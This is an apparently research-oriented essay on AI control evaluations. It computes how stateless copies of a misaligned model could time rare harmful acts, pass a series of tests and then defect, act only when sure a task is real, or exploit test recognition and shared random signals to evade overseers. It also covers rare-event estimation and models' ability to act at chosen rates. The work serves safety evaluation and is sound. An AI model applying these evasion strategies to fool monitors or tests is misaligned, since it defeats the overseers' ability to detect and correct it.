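A score of 75 per cent would be right if the overseers could learn the copies' habits before choosing their guess. They might do this by running the same weights many times and counting how often each letter comes up, provided the model behaves in those runs as it does in use. The blue team could write this procedure into the protocol. The protocol would still be fixed in advance, but the guess would depend on the counts, so copies that always chose A would soon lose every time. The evaluators would then need to find out whether the copies have a shared signal that the overseers can't see.

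### Computing the equilibria

The best strategy is easiest to compute for the team that can communicate most. For teams with a communication device, Celli and Gatti give a method whose running time grows only moderately with the size of the game. The problem is NP-hard for teams with only a shared signal and for teams with no device. Anagnostides, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games*, therefore look for any approximate equilibrium rather than the best one. Their method improves the team's strategy in small steps and then calculates a matching strategy for the opponent. It is practical at coarse precision, but at high precision the problem is as hard as any in the class continuous local search, which has no known fast general method. Maddila, Sabbadin and Vinyals, in *Efficiently Computing Approximate Nash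 Equilibria in Multi-Adversarial Team Games*, study the same search for a team that faces several adversaries. An approximate equilibrium can't replace the team-maxmin value in a safety score, because it may be one of the equilibria in which the team never wins. For teams with a shared signal, Carminati and colleagues convert the game into an equivalent one with perfect recall, which standard methods can solve. The converted game can grow exponentially with the amount of information that some members have and others lack. Their method is fastest when the members see nearly the same things, so it would suit instances that work from a common set of documents better than instances that each handle a different user's private files.

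## Calculation: how independent low-probability acts change the safety score

In the two-letter game, the team wins only if several choices fit together, but many real harms need just one act by one copy. Coordination still matters for these harms because, as in the permit office, only a planner can set the total number of acts.

### One act among 1,000 copies

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a model, each on one task. A single planner picks one copy and has it misbehave. Stateless copies with identical contexts can't divide roles like this, so each misbehaves with probability 1/1,000. The average is one act in both cases. (The figures for this example are plain arithmetic, not experimental results.)

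The planner always gets exactly one act. For the independent copies,

probability of no acts = (999/1,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 36.8 per cent

probability of exactly one act = 1,000 × (1/1,000) × (999/1,000)⁹⁹⁹ = 36.8 per cent

probability of two or more acts = the remaining 26.4 per cent.

If we add an overseer who catches each act with probability 1/2, independently of the others, the comparison between the two cases depends on what counts as success for the adversary.

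For harms that add up, such as small thefts, an evaluator might use the expected number of acts that the overseer misses. The planner's one act gets through half of the time, so its expected number is 0.5. The copies' expected number is 1,000 × (1/1,000) × (1/2), which is also 0.5. Expected numbers add up in the same way whether or not the acts are coordinated, so this rule can't distinguish the two cases.

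Other harms take time to develop. If copies plant flaws in a company's software, one discovery may lead the company to check everything and remove the rest. The adversary then wins only if at least one act passes and the overseer catches none. The planner wins half the time, so the safety score is 50 per cent. Each independent copy has a 1/2,000 chance of acting and getting caught, so the overseer catches nothing with probability (1,999/2,000)¹⁰⁰⁰, or 60.65 per cent. This includes the 36.77 per cent of cases in which no copy acts. The adversary wins in the remaining 23.88 per cent, so the safety score is about 76 per cent.

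Some harms, such as sending a secret file to an outsider, can't be undone. Suppose the company stops everything at the first catch, but the adversary wins if an act has already passed. Only the first act matters, because the adversary has won if it passes and can do nothing more if it doesn't. The planner again wins half the time. The copies produce at least one act with probability 63.2 per cent, and the first act passes in half of these cases. The copies therefore win 31.6 per cent of the time, which gives a safety score of about 68 per cent.

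| How the evaluator scores the outcome | Single planner, one act | 1,000 independent copies |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of uncaught acts | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Safety score if one catch undoes everything | 50% | 76% |
| Safety score if a catch only prevents later acts | 50% | 68% |

The copies do worse than the planner under the last rule because they often do nothing. When one catch undoes everything, acting more than once also lowers their score. In 7.7 per cent of cases, the first act passes but the overseer catches a later one, which accounts for the whole difference between 68 and 76.

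That difference depends on the overseer having an independent chance of catching each act. If the overseer recognises half of all possible tricks and every copy uses the same trick, the overseer catches all of the acts or none. Extra acts then don't increase the risk of discovery, and the score is 68 per cent under both rules.

The calculation fixes the rate at 1/1,000 to isolate the effect of coordination. The copies' scores therefore apply to only one strategy, which may not be their best. A red team that could choose another rate might lower those scores and narrow the gap.

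### What a clean test record shows

In a control evaluation, the red team chooses how often to act, so the evaluators know the rate. To find out how often the overseer catches the red team, the evaluators can have it act in every trial. With 1,000 such trials, they can measure a catch rate of one half to within about three percentage points. Rare events are a problem when the overseer almost never misses, or when the evaluators want to know how often ordinary copies misbehave without a red team's instructions.

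If an event has probability p in each trial, the chance that it never happens in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. An evaluator who runs 1,000 trials on copies that misbehave on average once in 1,000 runs therefore has a 37 per cent chance of seeing no misbehaviour.

After n clean trials, the usual 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the rate p that would produce such a record only 5 per cent of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives a rate of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this "rule of three" to surgeons who haven't yet had a disastrous complication with a procedure. They credit it to the statistician Hanley, who published it in 1983, and state it for samples of more than 30.

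After 3,000 clean trials, the upper bound is one act in 1,000 runs. At that rate, a million uses would produce 1,000 acts on average. Lowering the bound to one expected act in a million uses would take three million clean trials. Even then, the chance of at least one act could be as high as 63 per cent. Lowering that chance to 5 per cent would take about 58 million clean trials.

The number of trials needed to check a system's reliability rises quickly as the standard gets higher. A system that works 99.9 per cent of the time fails once in 1,000 runs, and one with "five nines" (99.999 per cent) fails once in 100,000. By the rule of three, checking the first standard takes 3,000 trials without a failure, and checking the second takes 300,000. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that tight bounds on such low failure rates require an impractically large number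 of model runs.

An upper bound is also a poor substitute for a best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious bounds can backfire when people use them in later calculations. It recommends that analysts express what they already know about the event as a probability distribution, called a prior, and then update it with the data. Even priors meant to be neutral can give different estimates. After 3,000 clean trials, a prior that treats every rate as equally likely gives an expected 333 acts in a million uses, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 167. Both estimates are well below the rule of three's upper bound of 1,000.

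Suppose all the copies can see a shared random signal and use it to misbehave together on one day in 1,000. Each copy still misbehaves in one run in 1,000. But if the evaluators run all 3,000 trials on the same day, they have a 99.9 per cent chance of seeing no misbehaviour, compared with 5 per cent for independent copies. The 3,000 trials give only as much evidence as one trial, because the copies either all misbehave that day or all behave. Applying the rule of three to these trials assumes that the copies share no signal.

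Repeated prompts cause a similar problem in more ordinary tests. If evaluators run 30 prompts 100 times each, and each prompt either always causes the failure or never does, the 3,000 runs provide only 30 useful trials. The upper bound on the share of harmful prompts is then about one in 10, not one in 1,000.

The rule also assumes that test inputs resemble the inputs in real use. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) imagine that one prompt in a hundred million makes a chatbot likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A million test prompts would probably include no such prompt, but ten billion prompts in real use would include about a hundred. Test results are also a poor guide to real use if the model can recognise tests and behave differently during them.

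### Estimating rare outputs with fewer samples

Evaluators using plain sampling can't draw as many outputs as a popular model produces in use. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) cite a report that ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day, so an output with probability one in a million would appear about 2,500 times a day. They estimate that reliably measuring an event with probability 1/100,000 may take around a million samples.

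Researchers therefore try to learn about rare outputs from smaller samples. One approach, importance sampling, makes the event more common and then corrects for the change. If an altered model gives a particular harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original, each such answer counts as one-thousandth of an answer. On average, an estimate with the right weights equals the original model's true rate.

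Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this idea on very small models with one, two or four layers. They asked how often a random input would make a chosen token (a word or piece of a word) the model's top prediction. They picked tokens whose true probabilities, measured with about 4.3 billion random inputs, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so plain sampling would almost always have found no such input.

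Two of the four methods used importance sampling to find inputs that produced the token. The other two fitted a probability distribution to the model's internal values or output scores and extrapolated to rarer cases. Importance sampling gave the better estimates. The simplest extrapolation method did barely better than guessing the same number for every token.

Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that methods that depend on finding a harmful input can fail because there may be too many inputs to search thoroughly. It calls for risk estimates that don't require finding a failure first. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code that nobody can feasibly reverse. Finding an input that produces a particular code is infeasible, but the probability that a random input produces it is easy to estimate because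 every code is about equally likely.

Parulekar and Liu (2026) returned to the same small models in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* and found that the search methods often estimated a probability of exactly zero for the rarest tokens. Their own method splits a rare event into a sequence of more common steps and multiplies the probabilities. If an event requires six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance once the previous step has occurred, the event has a one-in-a-million chance, but no single step is hard to observe.

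When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method did best on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more, one of Wu and Hilton's extrapolation methods did better because its estimates tended to be too high. Evaluators who underestimate how often a model misbehaves will report too high a safety score, so they may prefer a method that errs towards higher rates. If they use one, they should say so, because its estimates are not best guesses.

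Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to whole answers from larger models. They first gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests and took each model's most predictable answer to each request. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent.

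They then shifted the models' internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, sampled from these altered versions and reweighted the results. This required a tenth to a twentieth as many samples as plain sampling and produced matching estimates. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. However, each estimate applied to a specific wording, and one rewording of a request raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19 per cent. The method also relies on another language model to recognise harmful answers, and that model's mistakes affect the estimate.

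An altered model may also fail in different ways from the original, a problem that *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls under-coverage. If the altered model almost never produces a kind of failure that the original sometimes does, the few examples that appear carry very large weights and the estimate becomes unreliable. If none appear, the estimate is too low. In an example from a comment on the forum post *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, the altered model calls people "numbskull", while the original occasionally calls them "buffoon". A researcher who measures how insults become more common as the two models are mixed, and extrapolates back to the original, will miss "buffoon" entirely.

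Liu and colleagues use the original model rather than an altered one. They begin many answers, pause partway, and copy those that seem to be heading towards the rare event while dropping some of the others. Each copy gets a smaller weight so that copying doesn't inflate the estimate. If an unfinished answer stands for 1 per cent of all answers and they make ten copies, each copy stands for 0.1 per cent. They prove that the estimate is right on average even if they copy the wrong answers, although poor choices make it less precise. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) also adapts methods from statistical physics to sample unusual answers and estimate how common they are.

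### From test queries to a whole deployment

An estimate for one query doesn't give the risk from a million different ones. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure the probability that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour, even if the behaviour never appears during the test. They convert these probabilities to a scale on which the highest values tend to lie near a straight line. Then they fit a line to the ten highest and extend it to forecast how likely the most dangerous query in a larger set is to produce the behaviour.

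One test used queries asking Claude models for instructions on making dangerous substances. Forecasts based on 100 to 1,000 queries estimated the highest probability for any single query among 10,000 to 90,000. These forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, rising to 86 per cent when 900 queries were used to forecast for 90,000. The forecasts underestimated the risk in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the test queries. In a separate test using multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, the forecast probabilities were off by 0.05 on average.

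These tests assumed that queries in deployment came from the same source as the test queries. Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on prompts from real users labeled "toxic", and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its response with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. Extrapolating from a test set can't reveal a rare kind of dangerous prompt that the set lacks.

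They therefore trained models to make the forecasts more accurate. In a game where a chatbot had to keep a password secret, the training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. In a simple maze-like world with rare traps, it reduced the error by a factor of 14, but training the agent only to perform better reduced it about as much.

Jones and colleagues also estimate the chance that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour. If the queries have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ,

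chance of at least one act = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

The formula treats the outputs as independent once the queries are fixed, but it allows some queries to be much more dangerous than others. If 1,000 copies produce an average of one act between them, and each has probability 1/1,000 of acting, the chance of at least one act is 63 per cent. With the same average, the chance is 75 per cent if two copies each have probability 1/2 and the rest never act. It is 100 per cent, as under the single planner, if one copy is certain to act and the rest never do. Copies without shared memory can therefore come close to a planner's results if differences in their inputs concentrate the risk in a few copies. An evaluator who knows only the average rate can't tell how close they are.

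## Theory: testing copies that cannot tell a test from real use

Besides disrupting an adversary's plans, missing memory can make ordinary tests more informative. A model with harmful goals that can tell tests from real use can behave perfectly in every test. If it can't tell them apart, it has to risk either revealing itself in a test or missing a real opportunity to cause harm.

### Passing N tests

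*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) describes this dilemma as a game. A company has a model that may be aligned (it wants what the company wants) or misaligned. The company runs N tests and then decides whether to deploy the model for one real task. In each test and in the real task, the model chooses between a good act and a bad one. An aligned model always chooses the good act. A misaligned model gains R from a bad act in the real task, loses 1 from a good one, and gets 0 if the company does not deploy it.

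The tests look exactly like the real task, and the model remembers none of them. It knows the rules, including N, but not its place in the sequence. This makes it absentminded, so it has to choose the good act with the same probability g every time. A company could create this situation by running a fresh copy with the same starting context for each task.

Suppose the company deploys the model only after N good results. A misaligned model then reaches deployment with probability gᴺ. In real use it gains R with probability 1 − g and loses 1 with probability g, so

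expected payoff = gᴺ × (R(1 − g) − g) = gᴺ × (R − (R + 1)g).

At the peak, the slope NRgᴺ⁻¹ − (N + 1)(R + 1)gᴺ is zero. Dividing by gᴺ⁻¹ gives

g = NR ÷ ((N + 1)(R + 1)).

The table shows the results for a model with R = 3.

| Number of tests | Chance of a good act each time (g) | Chance of deployment | Chance of deployment and then a bad act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 23.4% |
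| 3 | 56.3% | 17.8% | 7.8% |
| 9 | 67.5% | 2.9% | 0.9% |

The first benefit to the company, which Chen and colleagues call *screening*, is that misaligned models sometimes choose the bad act in a test and reveal themselves. The second, *disciplining*, is that a misaligned model that gets through behaves well more often in real use than it would if it could tell real use from a test. As N grows, g rises towards R ÷ (R + 1), which is 75 per cent here. Each test is then less likely to catch the model, but there are more tests, and Chen and colleagues prove that the chance of passing them all always falls.

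If the company initially thought its model was as likely to be misaligned as not, nine clean tests would lower the probability of misalignment to about 3 per cent. But they would provide no evidence about the intentions of a model that remembers earlier tests and knows there are nine. If misaligned, such a model would choose the good act nine times and then the bad one, so its test record would match an aligned model's. An evaluator who assumes a single planner therefore can't count a clean record of this kind as evidence of good intentions.

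A shared random signal can also weaken the evidence. If the signal changes daily, nine tests run on the same day give no more evidence than one, as with the 3,000 trials in the earlier example. A misaligned model can then reach deployment 37.5 per cent of the time.

The calculation also assumes that the model sticks to the plan that looks best at the outset. Forgetful players may want to change their plans midway. If the absentminded driver planned to pass every exit, he might reach one, think it equally likely to be the first or the second, and expect a payoff of 2 from leaving but 1 from driving on. Chen and colleagues assume that the model reasons in a way that avoids such reversals. They argue that a model capable of strategic deception would probably reason this way, but this is an assumption about future systems.

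### When good behaviour costs the model nothing

In this example, a misaligned model is worse off always doing the good act than staying out of use. If it gained even a little from the good act in real use, enough tests would make it behave well all the time. For a model that gains 3 from the bad act and 1 from the good one, two tests are enough. The tests then no longer distinguish it from an aligned model, but it does no harm.

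A control evaluation also has to consider a more patient adversary, which cares only about causing harm and loses nothing by behaving well. Its chance of success is gᴺ × (1 − g), which is highest at g = N ÷ (N + 1). With nine tests, this is the earlier task of nine harmless runs followed by a harmful one, so the safety score is again 96.1 per cent. The adversary reaches deployment 38.7 per cent of the time. More tests would raise the score but never screen out this adversary, because it behaves well more often as tests are added and always keeps at least a 36.8 per cent chance of passing.

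Real deployments also involve more than one task. If one bad act in real use is enough to cause the harm, and nobody catches it in time, safety depends on the ratio of tests to real tasks. With one test for each real task, the same calculation gives a safety score of 75 per cent. With 1,000 tests before a million real tasks, the score is below 1 per cent, because an adversary that acts badly in about seven of every million runs will almost certainly pass the tests and almost certainly act badly at least once in use. The rule of three therefore still limits what clean tests can show, even if the model has no memory.

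### What the company can promise

In Chen and colleagues' game, a company can sometimes profit from deploying a misaligned model. The company gains G from a good act in real use and loses 1 from a bad one, so it profits on average from any model that behaves well with probability above 1 ÷ (G + 1). If the harm is ten times as large as the benefit, the threshold is 91 per cent. A model with R = 3 behaves well at most 75 per cent of the time, so the company's best option is to try to screen it out.

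If the harm and the benefit are equal, the threshold is only 50 per cent, and the company can do better by deploying the misaligned model too. It might announce a very long series of tests and promise to deploy any model that behaves well in at least 74 per cent of them. A misaligned model would then behave well just over 74 per cent of the time and almost always be deployed. This might be acceptable if the bad behaviour is occasional sloppy work, but not if the model might copy its own weights out of the laboratory.

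The 74 per cent rule works only if the company can commit to it. A company that profits from a misaligned model would be tempted to deploy it even after a poor result, and a model that foresaw this would have no reason to behave well. The strict rule works without commitment when the harm is large, because the company no longer wants to deploy the model after one bad act and does want to after enough clean tests. Without commitment, the company can't expect to do better than if it could identify every misaligned model and refuse to use it.

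Commitment matters much more if the model has memory. The company can keep such a model uncertain by choosing the number of tests at random. Suppose the company picks a number from 0 to 9 with equal probability and deploys the model after that many clean tests. Waiting doesn't help a misaligned model, because every round is equally likely to be the real task, and any round it spends behaving well might be its only chance. Its best plan is to choose the bad act immediately. The company catches it 90 per cent of the time, but has to deploy it untested when the number is 0.

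A suspicious company that draws a 0 will want to run a test anyway. The last possible round causes the same problem, because a model that has counted nine tests can tell that the next task is real. Chen and colleagues prove that without commitment, testing a model with memory never helps the company do better than deciding from its initial suspicion alone.

In 2026, Tewolde and colleagues compared search methods on 61 problems, including simulation problems that combine random testing with missing memory. In a simple one, the company runs up to two tests. Before each one, it has a 4/5 chance of going ahead with the test and otherwise deploys the model. The model gets 10 for a bad act in real use, 1 for a good act in real use and 0 if it fails a test. Its best plan is to choose the good act about 55 per cent of the time, which leads to deployment and a bad act in 22 per cent of cases. If the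 company always ran both tests, the model would choose the good act 74 per cent of the time, and deployment followed by a bad act would fall to 14 per cent of cases. Skipping tests at random stops a model with memory from counting them to learn when real use begins, but a model without memory cannot count them anyway.

The larger problems include several kinds of task and several rounds of real use. For example, a company might test a language model on essays, code and emotional support. Because the model can tell these apart, it may behave perfectly on essays to get the chance to sabotage code later, so the company would need enough tests of each kind.

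### Clues that give a test away

A model with no memory of earlier tests can still notice an implausible file name or a clumsy prompt. Chen and colleagues analyze the case where each task comes with an independent clue, either "test" or "real", that is correct with a fixed probability. For R = 3, their formulas give the following probabilities that a misaligned model passes every test.

| Accuracy of the clue | 9 tests | 99 tests | 999 tests |
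|---|---|---|---|
| No clue | 2.9% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 90% | 38.7% | 2.3% | almost 0% |
| 99% | 91.4% | 37.0% | 2.9% |

The model always behaves well when the clue reads "test", so the company learns something only when the clue is wrong. If the clue is wrong a tenth as often, the company needs about ten times as many tests.

Chen and colleagues prove that enough tests will still screen out this kind of misaligned model if every clue also appears in tests with at least some minimum frequency. The model must sometimes choose the bad act after at least one clue, because otherwise deployment would have negative value for it. If that clue keeps appearing in tests, the model will eventually choose the bad act in one of them.

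The proof fails if some clue appears only in real use. Suppose the model is certain that it is in real use on a share q of real tasks, and otherwise can't tell. If it chooses the bad act only when it is certain, it passes every test, however many are run. Its expected payoff from deployment is then 3q − (1 − q), which is positive if q is above 1/4. For the patient adversary, which loses nothing by behaving well, any q above 0 is enough.

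### Predicting the odds and predicting the choice

Even if a model couldn't recognise tests, testers could learn only how often it acts badly, not what it will do on a particular occasion. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, show how much less useful it can be to know the odds of an action than to predict the action itself. If a robot plays rock-paper-scissors at random, an opponent who learns its probabilities gains nothing, while one who can predict its next move wins every time. But if the robot's owner instead picks at random from three robots that each play only one move, an opponent can learn the chosen robot's move by testing it. Similarly, testers can discover a choice that training fixed once for all copies, but they can learn only the odds of a choice that each copy makes separately.

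In Kovařík and colleagues' trust game, Alice can lend $100,000 to Bob, whose robot will handle the money. If the robot cooperates, Alice and Bob each gain $20,000. If it defects, Bob keeps her $100,000. If Alice had no way to examine the robot, Bob would send one that defects and Alice would refuse to lend. But if she can pay $2,000 to examine it first, and the examination reveals what it will do, there is an equilibrium in which she sometimes examines it and sometimes lends without examining it, and both do better than if she refused to lend.

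If the examination reveals only the robot's probability p of cooperating, this equilibrium disappears. Lending is worth 120p − 100 to Alice, in thousands of dollars, so she will lend if p is at least 83.3 per cent. Bob has no reason to offer her more than that, because once she has paid $2,000 for the examination, she can't get it back by refusing to lend. But at 83.3 per cent the loan earns her nothing, so she would end up $2,000 worse off. She therefore neither examines the robot nor lends. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in any game where the robot sees Alice's decision before it acts, learning only this probability can't create an equilibrium that is better for both sides.

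Alice and Bob can both benefit if Alice has a safer option that the robot can't distinguish from full trust. Suppose this option pays each of them $10,000 if the robot cooperates and limits her loss to $25,000 if it defects. Alice then prefers full trust only if p is above 88.2 per cent. If Bob offered a lower p, she would switch to the safer option, and his expected gain would drop from about $29,000 to under $12,000. At 88.2 per cent, she expects to make about $5,900 from full trust, which is more than the examination costs. There is then an equilibrium in which both profit, although Bob still occasionally sends a robot that always defects. A company might get a similar benefit by giving a model limited access to its systems that looks to the model like full access.

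### How often models recognise tests

Current models are fairly good at telling tests from real use when asked. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a project by LASR Labs and the UK's AI Security Institute, gave 12 models records of tests and of real conversations and coding sessions. Each model's score is how often it rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

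A clue that is right 89 per cent of the time, for both tests and real tasks, would produce a score of 0.89. The best of these models are therefore close to the 90 per cent row in the table above, if their judgements behave like independent clues. But the score doesn't measure how often a model is certain. A model would score 0.75 if its clue were right three-quarters of the time, and a company could overcome that by running more tests. A model would also score 0.75 if it could identify half of all real tasks with certainty and couldn't tell the rest from tests. In that case, a misaligned model with R = 3 could pass any number of tests.

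The scores may also partly reflect which model wrote the replies. Every model that Li and colleagues compared on this point rated real sessions by Claude Opus 4.5 as more realistic than those by other models. The researchers could correct for only part of this effect.

However, a model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it while working. Researchers often count how many models mention, without prompting, that they are in a test, but Li and colleagues warn that this gives only a lower limit, since a model may recognise a test and not mention it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using the internal values of six openly available models, with scores above 0.7 on the same scale. This shows that the models contain the information, but not that they use it.

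Some evidence suggests that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, though so far only slightly. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing the model's internal signs of test awareness led to "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior", mainly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse. Anthropic's system card for the later Claude Opus 4.8 again describes modest effects on behaviour but calls the trend worth watching. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, and that readers should weigh it alongside the findings on test awareness. None of this measures what a model with a settled hostile plan would do, and such a model would have the strongest reason to use any clue that it was being tested.

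Companies can make tests much harder to recognise by building them from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations, removed everything after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. According to Digital Today's *OpenAI unveils deployment simulation to predict AI risks*, GPT-5.2 judged 99.72 per cent of traditional tests to be tests, compared with 5.12 per cent of the rebuilt conversations and 5.38 per cent of real ones. If a hostile model recognised traditional tests that reliably and behaved well whenever it did, it would pass all 100 in a set of 100 about three-quarters of the time. It could hardly use its suspicions to tell rebuilt conversations from real ones, because it would suspect both about equally often.

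Copying real use is harder when the model works with tools. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would commit a kind of misbehaviour they call calculator hacking 1.7 times per 100,000 conversations. The actual figure was 35.2, and they attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Their main experiments also left out the coding product Codex and conversations with attached files.

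*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also uses real traffic as its baseline. It reports that Beam mentioned being in a test about as often in most of its safety tests as in ordinary use. The exception was a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards.

Some suspicion may be unavoidable. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many of the worst risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that companies probably don't yet give to models, so a well-informed model could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone. This suspicion wouldn't distort the results if the same tasks made the model equally suspicious in real use. But until companies assign such tasks, they have no real examples to build the tests from, and they can't check how suspicious a model would be in real use.

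## Experiments: whether copies of a language model choose at random and independently

The calculations for stateless copies have so far assumed that a copy can choose at random. If each of 1,000 copies is to act with probability 1/1,000, a copy must be able to act at the rate given in its instructions, and the copies must choose independently. Researchers have tested both abilities, mostly with harmless tasks such as simulating coin tosses and naming trees.

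### Sampling a word and acting at a chosen rate

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and software outside the model draws one token according to those probabilities. Separate instances normally get separate draws. A setting called temperature controls the draw. At a temperature of 1, the software uses the probabilities unchanged, and at 0 it always takes the most likely token.

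The draw is random, but the model may still be unable to act at a chosen rate. Suppose a user asks for a coin toss and the model gives "heads" a probability of 99.9 per cent. The answer will be heads about 999 times in 1,000. To toss a fair coin, the model would have to give "heads" and "tails" 50 per cent each or, if it writes out some reasoning first, average 50 per cent across all the reasoning it might have written. Each copy of the model would draw separately, but all the copies would have the same bias.

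An adversary that acts at the wrong rate can lose most of its chance of success. In the earlier example where one catch undid everything, 1,000 independent copies acting at a rate of 1/1,000 gave a safety score of 76 per cent. If the copies aimed for that rate but acted only once in 10,000 runs, they would usually do nothing and the score would be 95 per cent. If they acted once in 100 runs, the overseer would almost always catch at least one of them, and the score would be 99 per cent.

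### Marbles, coins and dice

Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, tested whether models give words the probabilities that a text implies. In one prompt, someone draws a marble blindly from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red ones, and the text stops just before naming its colour. GPT-4o gave "red" a probability of 99.7 per cent, when it should have been about 50 per cent. Two copies of GPT-4o answering this prompt separately would therefore agree 99.4 per cent of the time, instead of about half the time.

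The full test had about 200,000 problems. Some were about marbles, some were short stories with the same structure (lightning strikes one tree in a mixed grove, for example), and some were requests for a whole number drawn evenly from a range. The researchers read the probabilities of 12 models directly rather than estimating them from samples. On the marble and story problems, every model was further from the correct odds than a crude rule that always gave 70 per cent to the more numerous option, and further than probabilities picked at random.

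Irrelevant details had a large effect. When a prompt listed purple before white, GPT-4o-mini favoured purple in all 100 test problems, however many there were of each colour. When white came first, it nearly always favoured whichever colour was more common. The training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant also narrowed the models' choices. In the marble problems, it reduced the spread of their probabilities, measured as entropy, to 47 per cent of the correct amount, but made them more likely to name a valid colour.

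A later update, Kensho's *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (2025), found that newer models were "not obviously better". GPT-5.2 always favoured the more numerous colour, and GPT-4.1-mini almost always favoured the first one listed. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 could be tested only with their reasoning switched off, so the results don't show how they would do with it on.

Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, asked GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat to carry out ten random tasks, such as tossing a coin, rolling a die and drawing a card. They ran each prompt five times unchanged and five times with an added phrase such as "fair" or "uniformly at random". Each model answered heads on all ten coin tosses and 4 on all ten die rolls. GPT-4.1 assigned the 4 an average probability of 96 per cent without the word "fair" and 92 per cent with it, while the correct probability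 is 16.7 per cent.

Asking for randomness sometimes made the choice less random. When the prompt asked for a card uniformly at random, DeepSeek-Chat's average probability for the card it named rose from about 60 per cent to over 99 per cent. But five runs per prompt are too few to measure a rate, and one of DeepSeek-Chat's figures is hard to explain. When the prompt for a die roll left out the word "fair", its average probability for a 4 was only about 30 per cent, yet it rolled a 4 in all five runs, which should happen in about one of every 400 sets of five.

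### Training models to follow stated odds

Models can learn to choose at random more accurately. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, trained 12 open models on prompts that each asked for one random number from a named distribution. One version of the training gave the model the correct probability for every possible next token, and the other showed it numbers drawn from the distribution.

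The researchers then drew 1,000 numbers for each test prompt, including prompts for 12 kinds of distribution left out of the training. Both versions reduced the gap between the drawn numbers and the correct distribution by a median factor of two to four. No temperature setting gave the untrained models both valid answers and a good match to the distribution.

The training also affected answers to requests unrelated to numbers. Baldelli and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each of 102 prompts that asked for a random item, such as a city, animal or food. The table gives the share of distinct answers.

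| Model | Before training | After training on correct probabilities | After training on drawn numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 10.9% | 49.1% | 35.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5.8% | 40.1% | 30.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 36.2% | 73.0% | 77.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.4% | 18.8% | 17.9% |

The share rose significantly for eight of the 12 models under both versions, and fell for the smallest Qwen model and both Llama models. The clearest drawback was weaker arithmetic reasoning.

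A red team that is allowed to train the model could presumably improve the model's control over its odds in a similar way. These results are weak evidence about very low rates, however, because 1,000 draws are barely enough to distinguish a rate of 1/1,000 from one of 1/10,000. *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* reports that some recent frontier models can act at very low rates with fair accuracy when asked. An evaluator therefore can't conclude from the coin and marble experiments that a model is unable to keep to a small rate.

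### How often copies give the same answer

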